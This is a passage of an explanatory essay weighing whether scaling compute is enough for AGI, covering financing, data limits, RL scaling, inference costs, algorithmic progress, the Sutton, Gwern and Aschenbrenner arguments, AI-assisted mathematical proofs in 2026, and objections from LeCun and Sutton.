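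Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), written two months before that fall, argued that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit. Its evidence was Anthropic's financing. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and lenders have since committed nearly the whole sum. That includes $34.5 billion for chips. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stops paying. The lenders charged 5.75% interest on most of the $30 billion and 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that Broadcom did not support. Google gave similar support for the data centres.

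The deal is good evidence that lenders will accept a promise of future revenue when a richer company backs it, but weaker evidence that they would do so for deals many times larger. Google, one of the two backers, was short of cash by the autumn.

Revenue is the strongest reason to expect more investment. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue rose from $30 billion to $105 billion between January and August 2026. It also points out that if revenue kept tripling each year, it would equal today's world economy in about six years, so the growth must either slow down or transform the economy.

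LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports that Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to invest up to $1.163 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading laboratories can no longer take chips from others, quadrupling compute every year would require total investment to more than double every year. Even if investment only doubled each year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $8 trillion in 2030, or roughly 7% of today's world output. Epoch AI thinks that is possible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

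*Slowdown After 2028*, an online essay, reaches a similar date. It expects funding growth to end around 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. After that, compute would grow mainly through better chips, and repeating this decade's increase in pretraining compute would take until about 2050. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* is more optimistic and argues that all the main trends can continue to 2030. It names changes in investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most likely reasons for a slowdown. These forecasts disagree mostly about the years after 2030.

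### Human-written and synthetic text

The supply of human-written text is limited, however much money developers have. In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032.

Under the Chinchilla rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a stock of 300 trillion tokens is the right amount for a model with 15 trillion parameters. Training that model would take 6 × 15 trillion × 300 trillion, or 2.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is about 54 times Grok 4's compute, a level that training runs would reach about two and a half years after Grok 4 if compute kept growing fivefold a year. The rule also implies that the text needed grows with the square root of compute, or about 2.2 times a year, and the amount people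 write does not grow that fast.

Models that use only part of their network for each token tend to need more text per active parameter, so they reach the data limit earlier. A commenter in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), an online discussion of Ord's work on RL, puts their limit at 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as training on new text. Four times the tokens and four times the parameters use 16 times the compute, so repetition delays the limit by less than two years at the present rate of compute growth.

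Earlier warnings about data and compute limits came too soon. The Skeptic in Patel's *Will scaling work?* said in December 2023 that high-quality text would run out the following year, yet OpenAI's base models were still improving in 2026. The Skeptic also estimated that a model able to write a scientific paper would need 10³⁵ FLOP and 100,000 times more data than was available. OpenAI has since reported new results on open problems in mathematics from models that must have used far less compute. The estimate assumed that progress would come from pretraining on more and more text, but developers found other ways to improve their models.

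One way to keep data growing is to train models on data that models generate. This synthetic data has no fixed stock to run out, so no one can give a date when it will limit scaling. People disagree about whether a model can learn new abilities from its own output. Patel's Believer says that a model that solves one problem in 100 can train on its successes until it solves ten, then 90, and then move on to harder problems. The model only has to be better at judging an answer than at producing one. The Skeptic replies that this brings out abilities the model already had from pretraining.

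Reasoning models have shown that the ladder works well where software can check the answer. They have not settled the Skeptic's point, and *Slowdown After 2028* still reports signs that reasoning training mostly brings out what the base model had already learned. The practical limit on synthetic data is therefore the supply of varied tasks with reliable checks, which is much harder to measure than a stock of text.

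### Ord on reinforcement learning

Developers turned to reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning as larger pretraining runs became expensive and seemed to bring smaller gains. RL also offered cheap gains because companies had been spending so little on it. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord argues that these gains were cheap only temporarily.

His evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's own charts. The o1 announcement plotted accuracy on AIME, the olympiad qualifying exam, against inference compute and RL compute, both on logarithmic scales. A 100-fold increase in inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to about 80%, while the same increase in RL compute raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The RL line was about half as steep, so moving from 20% to 80% through RL would take 10,000 times (100 × 100) as much compute. In a chart from the o3 launch, accuracy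 rose from about 26% to 88% as RL compute grew 10,000-fold, which fits this estimate.

Ord then compared RL with pretraining. Each GPT generation used roughly 100 times more training compute than the last, and earlier estimates suggested that a model needs about 1,000 times more inference compute to get the same benefit. If RL compute has to grow by twice as many factors of ten as inference compute for the same gain, matching one generation's improvement would take a million times more RL compute.

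Scaling up RL looked cheap because labs started with very little of it. If RL costs 1% as much as pretraining, ten times more RL raises the total training cost by only about 9%. But at the launch of Grok 4, xAI showed a chart suggesting that its RL compute had caught up with its pretraining compute. From that point, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total cost by 5.5.

He also found that most of the gain came from longer reasoning. In an early reasoning model, RL improved the answers somewhat at a fixed length, but it improved them much more by letting the model make good use of chains of thought about 30 times as long. The operator pays for that extra length every time someone uses the model.

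Critics in *How Well Does RL Scale?* objected that RL raises the level at which performance plateaus as a model reasons for longer, which extra inference alone cannot do. Ord largely accepted this, but maintained that users still have to pay for long reasoning to get the benefit. He also conceded that his remark about losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence sounded stronger than he intended.

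Another commenter questioned the millionfold figure, guessing that matching the gain from 100 times more pretraining would take between 1,000 and 10,000 times more RL. RL yields little information per unit of compute, but a constant disadvantage would shift the curve without flattening it. Part of the flattening might come from answers growing longer during training, so that each RL step uses more compute. Developers could limit that growth and collect better tasks.

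Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) adds that OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis and that Ord estimated slopes from a handful of points. The gains from more compute also depend heavily on the training method. In one comparison at much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much from each increase in compute as a standard one.

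Ord's general finding that RL gains depend heavily on longer reasoning holds up well, and Epoch AI agrees with it. The millionfold figure is less reliable because it multiplies one rough ratio by another. Ord also wrote before OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again in 2026.

### Running costs

A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every user. Inference costs grow with the number of users and how much each one uses the model. Ord notes that many consumers pay less than $1 a day for AI. If the next large improvement required 1,000 times more inference, the same use would cost them up to $1,000 a day. His critics answer that businesses would pay more for a model that can complete longer tasks.

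Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* suggests a better measure, the cost of the AI's work as a share of what a person would charge. A week's work takes more tokens than an hour's. If that share stays constant as tasks get longer, the cost per task can keep rising without making AI uneconomic. Redwood suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, but it illustrates the argument with made-up data.

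The cost of a fixed level of ability also falls quickly. Reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2 costs more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months. Across many tests, Epoch AI very roughly estimates that the cost falls 5 to 10 times a year. At the tenfold rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. But small models that imitate larger ones tend to do better on tests than in ordinary use, so the practical saving may be smaller.

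Falling prices do not help much if demand rises faster than supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run a given model grows 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use grows about tenfold. The demand figure is uncertain because it mixes large and small models. If it is roughly right, the newest models will become more expensive to use, and many people will turn to smaller ones. Companies will also have to choose more often between serving customers and training the next model.

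### Better algorithms in place of more compute

Better algorithms can make up for some of the missing compute. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which doubles when a new method needs half as much calculation for the same result. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had halved about every eight months since 2012. That rate multiplies effective compute by about 2.8 each year, and their range of 5 to 14 months per halving gives a yearly multiple between 1.8 and 5.3.

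Estimates based on prices are higher and vary much more. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed score falls by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the score. These figures also reflect cheaper chips, competition between sellers and models tuned to particular tests, so they overstate algorithmic progress. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) adds that many record scores came from models that cost more to run, so progress per dollar is slower than the scores alone suggest.

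*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* argues that progress would continue even if spending stopped growing, using a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. With hardware improving by a factor of 1.4 a year, effective compute would still grow by a factor of 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 19 months. At present, raw compute grows fivefold a year, which combines with the improvement in algorithms to give 15-fold yearly growth, or tenfold about every 10 months. On these figures, progress would run at roughly half its current pace if spending stopped growing. If algorithms improved at the lowest rate in Ho's range, a tenfold gain without spending growth would take about two and a half years.

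This calculation assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, but there is evidence against that. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues tested the main improvements of 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain only a small part of the estimated gain. Most of the gain came from the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs, whose advantage over its predecessor grows with compute. Researchers also need compute to test new ideas, so a freeze in spending could slow algorithmic progress too, unless AI systems take over enough of the research to compensate.

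## The case that scale is enough

Three essays contain most of the case that scaling is enough for AGI. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, wrote the first in 2019. The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen wrote the second in 2020, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, wrote the third in 2024. Together they support an argument with three premises.

1. General methods that can use more compute have beaten methods that people built by hand.
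2. Barriers that critics expected to stop neural networks have fallen as the networks grew.
3. No ceiling on the improvement has appeared.
4. So the best default forecast is that improvement will continue until it reaches AGI.

Because the conclusion is only a default, someone can accept all three premises and still reject it by pointing to a particular obstacle.

### General methods against built-in knowledge

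*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) draws the first premise from 70 years of AI research. Computation keeps getting cheaper, but researchers tend to plan as if the amount available were fixed, so they build what human experts know into their systems. This helps at first, but the gains level off, and a simpler method that uses the added computation eventually overtakes the hand-built one.

Sutton's examples come from four fields. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, once programs combined search with learning from games against themselves. In a speech recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced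 hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes. Sutton concluded that search and learning are the two kinds of method that seem to keep improving no matter how much compute is added.

These examples support the premise, but they show only which of two approaches won, not how capable the winning approach can become. Deep search produced a superb chess player and nothing more general. Someone also had to invent each winning method. Modern vision networks still have convolution built in, a design that looks for the same pattern in every part of an image, and Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the algorithmic progress in language models to the transformer. So someone could accept Sutton's whole lesson and still expect AGI to need another such invention. Sutton later became a critic of LLMs.

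### Why predicting text might require understanding

Gwern wrote *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) after OpenAI announced GPT-3, which was 117 times as large as GPT-2. He had expected the gains from size to tail off at around 100 billion parameters, but GPT-3 had 175 billion and its results still followed the earlier trend. It could also pick up new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, though nobody had trained it to. Gwern saw this as part of a wider pattern, the "blessings of scale", in which faults of small networks, such as unstable training and poor generalisation, disappear once the networks and their data are large enough. His strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they need only train ever larger networks to reach AGI. More sophisticated behaviour will emerge, he argues, because it is the easiest way to do well on so much varied data.

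He explains why text prediction should lead there using the loss, which he measures in bits per character. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits. Learning which letters are common brings this down to about 5, and learning to spell brings it to 3 or 4. At about 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, and people reach about 0.7.

The errors that remain near the end of training are rare but hard to remove. A model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" loses less than 0.02 bits per character compared with one that is always right. Other errors include forgetting that a character has died, or predicting that ice cream will melt in a freezer. Gwern concluded that the last small gains require the most intelligence, and that a model able to predict text as well as a person would have to understand it as well as a person does.

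Gwern thought scale would keep a model from memorising its data instead of learning general rules. A network can store tens of thousands of individual sums in the space that a general rule for addition would take up, but it doesn't have room for every sum on the internet. With enough examples, predicting the text with the rule takes less space than memorising the sums, so the network learns the rule in training.

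This argument gives a reason to think that an ideal predictor would need understanding, but not that any model we can afford to build will come close to ideal. Gwern himself acknowledged that the method might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, or that the models might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason. He set these doubts aside because GPT-3 had worked, though he admitted that he knew of nobody who had predicted, in numbers, when its abilities would appear. He was right that much greater abilities were coming, but OpenAI got many of them by using reinforcement learning to teach its models to reason, during years when their pretraining loss barely changed.

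### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner turned the argument into a forecast with dates. In *I. From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he measured the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Separate gains in effective compute multiply together, so their orders of magnitude can be added.

| Source of growth | GPT-2 to GPT-4, 2019 to 2023 | GPT-4 to the end of 2027 (forecast) |
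|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 3.5 to 4 | 2 very likely, 3 plausible |
| Better algorithms | 1 to 2 | 1 to 3, best guess 2 |
| Effective compute | 4.5 to 6 | 3 to 6, best guess about 5 |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's estimates, by which GPT-4 took 3,000 to 10,000 times as much training compute as GPT-2. For algorithms, Aschenbrenner relied on a long record in image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed score fell by about half an order of magnitude a year between 2012 and 2021. Epoch AI had found a similar rate for language models. His best guess of 5 depends on the larger of his two figures for training compute (3 + 2 = 5). With the smaller one, the total would be 4.

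Five orders of magnitude is a factor of 100,000. If GPT-4 took three months (about 130,000 minutes) to train, then in 2027 a leading company could repeat the training in about a minute.

Aschenbrenner left a third source of progress out of the total because he could not measure it on the same scale. He called it "unhobbling", meaning changes that let a trained model use abilities it already has. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that GPT-4's base model completed 5% of a set of tasks. The figure rose to 20% with the further training GPT-4 received before its release, and to nearly 40% with later training and better tools.

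He expected the largest gain of this kind to come from longer thinking. Models in 2024 could use only hundreds of tokens coherently on a problem, and he thought a small amount of RL might teach them to use millions. In the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more inference compute had replaced one order of magnitude of training compute. At that rate, four more orders of magnitude of inference compute would be worth about three of training compute. Ord later estimated that 1,000 times more inference matches 100 times more training, which would lower the figure to about 2.7.

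The last step, from effective compute to ability, is the weakest. Aschenbrenner compared GPT-2 to a preschool child, GPT-3 to a child in elementary school and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. He argued that another jump of the same size would produce systems that outperform people with PhDs, and he thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 models could do an AI researcher's job. But nobody measured the school levels, and GPT-4 passed exams that most students fail while failing at tasks that children manage. He also assumed that equal multiples of compute bring equal jumps in ability, which the scaling laws do not establish.

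### How the forecasts have fared

Training compute has grown at about the rate he expected. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and that Grok 4, from July 2025, used 5 × 10²⁶, a 25-fold increase (1.4 orders of magnitude) in a little over two years. A run only four times as large as Grok 4's would reach his "very likely" figure of two orders of magnitude above GPT-4. Three orders of magnitude would take 40 times Grok 4's compute, which developers would reach in late 2027 if compute kept growing fivefold a year.

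In *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a later chapter, Aschenbrenner predicted that the first 1-gigawatt cluster would arrive in about 2026. Amazon's site in Indiana has since passed 1 gigawatt. He also expected models to master GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions, within a generation or two. The best model then scored about 60%, compared with about 80% for people with PhDs in the relevant field. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post from May 2026, reports a later record of 94.3%. His account of longer thinking also held up well, because three months after the essay appeared, OpenAI previewed o1, a model that spends more time reasoning before it answers.

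Leopold Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast was too high. He expected one leading company to earn $100 billion a year from AI by about mid-2026, but according to You and Bye, OpenAI and Anthropic reached that level only in August, and only with their revenues combined. *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026), written partly with AI, grades three of his major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

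Most of the successful predictions so far concern inputs and tests. Critics who expected the inputs to stall by now were wrong, but the main forecast runs to the end of 2027. Aschenbrenner himself wrote that there was "a very real chance things stall out" if developers could not overcome the shortage of text.

### Barriers that fell, and what brought them down

His favourite example of a barrier that models have overcome is MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. When researchers released it in 2021, the best models solved about 5% of the problems, and the researchers warned in the accompanying paper that larger budgets and more parameters would be an impractical way to achieve strong mathematical reasoning. A year later the best score was 50%, and by 2024 it was above 90%.

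But the paper also said that progress would probably need new algorithms, and there is some truth in that. Minerva, the model that scored 50%, got about a third of that score from generating many answers and choosing the most common one. It also had extra training on mathematical and scientific text and wrote out its reasoning. The claim that size alone would not be enough was never really tested, although the prediction of slow progress was badly wrong.

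*larger language models may disappoint you*, an early sceptical post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that bigger models would remain weak at abstract reasoning and that "little will come of it". That also looks wrong in 2026, although the models that refuted it were built using much more than larger pretraining.

The Epoch Capabilities Index tracks the pace of AI progress by combining many benchmarks into one scale, based on estimates of how hard each test is and how able each model is. The scale's units are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

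| Model | Date | Index | Points gained per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

Epoch AI found that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. This speedup coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, so it is weak evidence about the effect of larger pretraining alone.

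AI models went from solving almost none of FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of research-level mathematics problems, to solving all of it in 14 months. At its launch in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of 50 problems. In September 2026, according to the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from different sets of problems, because Epoch AI cut Tier 4 to 43 corrected problems in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. OpenAI also commissioned the benchmark and has seen many of its problems, although that cannot easily explain success on nearly all of them.

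The evidence from Humanity's Last Exam is less clear. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI released the test, which has about 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects, in January 2025. The best models then scored below 10%. By November 2025, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, or 45.8% when the model could search the web and run code. Companies usually report these scores themselves. The answer key is also unreliable in places. FutureHouse, a research organisation, found in July 2025 that published research contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers it checked, so a model would have to reproduce mistakes to score close to 100%.

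### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

Open problems avoid some of these difficulties, because no answer exists for a model to have memorised. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars and used 10,000 AI agents. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, said OpenAI had followed the route that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been taking. OpenAI denies any wrongdoing. In November mathematicians still thought the proof appeared correct but had not been fully vetted, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude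 helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step. OpenAI warned that those without Lean proofs could contain errors, as The Next Web reported. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* said in late November that confirming the solutions could take some time.

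The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, has had far more checking. It is the conjecture that all "non-trivial" zeros of the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, have a real part of exactly 1/2. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November. Eisenstadt and Metz reported in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that he published it on his own website and that Anthropic declined to comment. He released about 17 million lines of Lean but no conventional written proof, and said that Claude had "far outpaced" him near the end.

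Nobody can read 17 million lines, so confidence depends on the checking software. Lean's kernel, a small core program, confirms that every step follows from the axioms. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others.

The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" in the proof (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several checkers accepted the reasoning. Two of those checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

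On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version of about 76,000 lines, again made with Claude. *黎曼猜想证明通过独立验证* (听雨, 2026), a report for QbitAI, describes how Andrew Sutherland at MIT and Michael Rubinstein's team at the University of Waterloo rebuilt it separately. It passed six checkers and depends only on Lean's three standard axioms.

Human understanding is further behind. Rubinstein has explained the central argument in 15 steps, but Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes his 265-page account as incomplete. It also reports that Alpöge admitted he was joking when he said a written proof would fill 250,000 pages. At the start of December, Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reported no known substantive error, although people had not yet fully reviewed the longer written versions. The Clay prize requires publication in a peer-reviewed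 journal and two years of scrutiny.

Other claims from the same weeks have less evidence. Axiom Math announced an extension to further functions on 29 November. An independent check confirmed that its code compiles, but the proof assumes three outside theorems, and someone still has to check that the code states them correctly. Mowshowitz also lists an Anthropic proof that VP differs from VNP, which is a claim about how difficult algebraic calculations are. He mentions no outside check of the proof.

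The Riemann proof is very probably correct, and it refutes the view that systems built on LLMs can only rearrange known results. It is weaker evidence that scale is enough, because Anthropic has not published how much compute the model used or how its training differed from that of earlier models. Alpöge, an expert, also worked with the model for weeks, and mathematics is one of the subjects best suited to RL.

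### No ceiling seen and no ceiling

The third premise is true as far as the measurements go, but a ceiling can stay invisible until a trend is close to it. Suppose some ability grows exponentially at first and then levels off at a maximum K. The standard curve of this kind is

f = K × eˣ / (1 + eˣ),

where x rises steadily with time. Without a ceiling, the curve would be K × eˣ. The first curve falls short of the second by exactly f/K, the share of the maximum already reached. At 5% of the maximum, the data lie only 5% below a curve with no ceiling at all, and few measurements of AI are precise enough to detect that.

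Benchmarks cannot settle the question, because a model that has solved every problem in one, such as FrontierMath Tier 4, cannot show further progress on it. Counting the barriers that models have overcome is also biased, since people remember those barriers and stop discussing tests once models pass them. Some barriers remain. In the same week that he reported the Riemann proof, Mowshowitz wrote that AIs "remain remarkably bad" at writing.

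Still, the lack of a visible limit is some evidence that scaling will keep working. Training compute grew by about five orders of magnitude between GPT-2 and Grok 4, and models improved throughout. A prediction that progress was about to stop would nearly always have been wrong, so the trend is a good guide to the next one or two orders of magnitude, but it is a much poorer guide to the next five. Nobody knows how many AGI requires, so the trend is stronger evidence that models will be considerably better in two years than that they will reach AGI.

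### Scale or better methods

Sceptics object that scale gets the credit for recent gains that came from practice on similar tasks, new training methods and tools. Much of this is correct. METR's results for GPT-4 improved eightfold without a change of base model, and Aschenbrenner thought that algorithms, including unhobbling, might account for most of the progress. Developers also train reasoning models on huge numbers of mathematics and programming problems, so it is unsurprising that the models do best in those subjects.

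A model cannot have memorized a proof that nobody had found, though practice on similar problems probably explains much of its success. Tools seem to matter less, at least on broad tests of knowledge. They added 8 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best score without tools had risen by more than 27 points in under a year.

Proponents usually reply that the new methods work because of scale. Jason Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that asking models to reason step by step helped only those with about 100 billion parameters or more. Reinforcement learning needs a base model that sometimes succeeds, since a model that always fails gets no reward to learn from. The new methods are also ways of using more compute, as Sutton's lesson would suggest. But developers have since taught much smaller models to reason by training them on the output of larger ones, so size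 is not always essential.

Separating the effect of compute from that of training methods would require varying each while holding the other fixed. The leading companies have not published such a comparison for their largest models. Without one, the objection succeeds against anyone who credits larger pretraining alone. For the wider view, which also counts better methods, the objection means that the forecast depends partly on new ideas as useful as o1, which companies can't schedule the way they can order chips years ahead. Aschenbrenner answered that individual discoveries look random but their combined effect has been steady for a decade. It is reasonable to bet that this will continue, but the bet extrapolates from the work of researchers rather than from a property of neural networks.

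### Necessary, and perhaps sufficient

Hassabis is more cautious. At an Axios event in December 2025, he said that companies must push scaling as far as it will go, because it will be at least a key component of AGI and could be all of it. He has also said that AGI might need one or two more big innovations. DeepMind's position has moved towards scaling over the years. In 2020, Gwern attributed to the company a "weak scaling hypothesis" that researchers would have to invent the parts of an artificial brain one by one and could then scale up each part.

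The cautious position is easier to defend than the maximalist one because it is consistent with either outcome, but for the same reason it predicts less. It is also compatible with AGI arriving soon. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI possible within five years. If only one or two ideas are missing, companies with enormous data centres could test candidates quickly and scale up whatever worked.

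In the same article, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, said that AI systems still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. If the Riemann proof counts as a breakthrough, AI gained the second ability within six months, at least in mathematics, but still lacks the first.

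## What current methods may lack

Vinyals's complaint that AI systems still cannot learn from experience is one of several objections to the idea that scale is enough. Most respondents to a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence thought scaling was unlikely to lead to AGI. Critics make five main technical arguments: text cannot teach a machine how the world works, models need far more examples than people do, skill at known tasks is not intelligence, neural networks are unreliable without symbolic reasoning, and models stop learning once developers release them. Some critics also made predictions, and enough time has passed to check several of them.

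### Text and the physical world

LeCun argues that a machine that learns only from text misses most of what any child knows. He compares what an LLM reads with what a small child sees. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes. A model trained on 20 trillion tokens, at about 3 bytes each, has taken in 6 × 10¹³ bytes, roughly half as much. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports the other half of his comparison, that a person would need about 400,000 years to read all the text on the internet.

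Counting raw bytes exaggerates the child's advantage, because successive moments of vision are almost identical, while text carries much more information per byte. LeCun has answered that this redundancy is useful, since a system can learn to predict only what is partly predictable. A better objection to the byte count, made by Patel (2026) in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that blind and deaf people miss most of these bytes and are just as intelligent as everyone else. But blind children still touch things and move around, so this is stronger evidence against the importance of vision than against the importance of physical experience.

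LeCun also made a prediction that failed. In a January 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this from text. Within about a year, chatbots were correctly answering that the object moves. Models can evidently learn more about the physical world from text than he thought, at least for answering questions about it.

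LeCun's objection is much stronger for robots than for office work. Patel notes that a person can learn to operate a robot arm remotely within hours, but AI still cannot use one for complex, open-ended tasks, even with millions of hours of recorded demonstrations.

### Errors that accumulate

LeCun has a second argument, which concerns how LLMs write. They produce one token at a time, and he supposes that each token has some probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The probability that an answer of n tokens is still correct is then

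P = (1 − e)ⁿ.

In a March 2023 talk, Yann LeCun concluded that language models that generate text one token at a time were "doomed" because their errors accumulate. If each token has an independent 1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 100 tokens has a 37% chance of being correct, and an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 0.004% chance.

The formula treats every error as final, but a model that notices a mistake can go back and correct it. Suppose that at each step, a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e, and a model on the wrong track recovers with probability r. Over a long answer, the share of steps spent on the right track settles at r / (r + e). If e is 1% and r is 10%, that share is about 91%, and it stays there as the answer gets longer.

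Reasoning models fit this second picture much better. LeCun's formula implies that o1 should have done worse the longer it reasoned, but it did better. In the work on the Riemann hypothesis, the proof checker Lean rejected invalid steps, so the model could try again. LeCun's argument still applies where nobody can detect the error in time or undo it, such as when an AI agent has paid the wrong person.

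### LeCun's alternative

LeCun wants machines to learn a world model, which he defines as a system that predicts the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). A machine with such a model can plan by comparing the predicted results of different actions.

If a camera pans across a room, nobody can know exactly what will come into view, so a model trained to predict the video pixel by pixel produces a blurry average. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a summary of the scene instead. The best-known version is Meta's V-JEPA 2, which learns from video.

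1. The system cuts a clip into small blocks and hides many of them.
2. A network called an encoder turns the visible blocks into lists of numbers, which describe their content in an abstract form.
3. A second network, the predictor, uses these numbers to predict the corresponding numbers for the hidden blocks.
4. A copy of the encoder, which sees the whole clip, supplies the right answers, and training reduces the difference between the two.

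If the encoder gave the same numbers for every clip, the predictions would be perfect but useless. To prevent this, the copy in step 4 learns only indirectly, as its parameters slowly follow those of the main encoder.

For robots, the researchers kept the encoder fixed and trained a new predictor on 62 hours of video of a moving robot arm. This predictor also receives the arm's movements, so it learns what each movement does. To carry out a task, the system receives a picture of the goal and uses the predictor to test many sequences of movements. It picks the sequence whose predicted result is closest to the goal, makes the first movement in that sequence, and plans again.

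*World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the V-JEPA 2 system named the action correctly in 77.3% of clips in a test of motion understanding. In a test on cooking videos, its five guesses included the cook's next action 39.7% of the time. It also controlled robot arms without any training on the specific task. Meta reported that the arms succeeded in 65% to 80% of attempts to pick up and place unfamiliar objects. These are simple tasks. *V-JEPA 2* (2025), the paper that introduced the system, also says it planned "with given subgoals", which means people had already divided the work into stages.

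V-JEPA 2's training weakens LeCun's comparison with the child. Learning to control an arm from 62 hours of robot data is impressive, but the system had first trained on more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake, and the system understands far less than a four-year-old. The video had less detail than human sight and the system could not act during that training, which may explain some of the gap. Still, if lack of sensory data were the main problem, a million hours should have done more to solve it. JEPA also improves with scale, so LeCun's proposal would change what developers scale without much weakening the case for large computers.

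### Learning from fewer examples

In a September 2025 interview with Patel, Sutton criticised LLMs, which many people cite as proof of his bitter lesson. He argued that an LLM learns what a person would say in a given situation, while an animal learns what will happen if it acts. The animal has a goal and finds out whether it succeeded, but predicting text provides no such feedback about the world. Sutton suspected that LLMs would prove to be another case of researchers building in human knowledge, and that systems that learn from their own experience would overtake them.

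Reinforcement learning partly answers this objection, since a model trained on mathematics problems has a goal and gets feedback on whether it reached it. Sutton replied that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the world behaves. He gave no date by which the better systems would arrive, so his forecast is hard to test.

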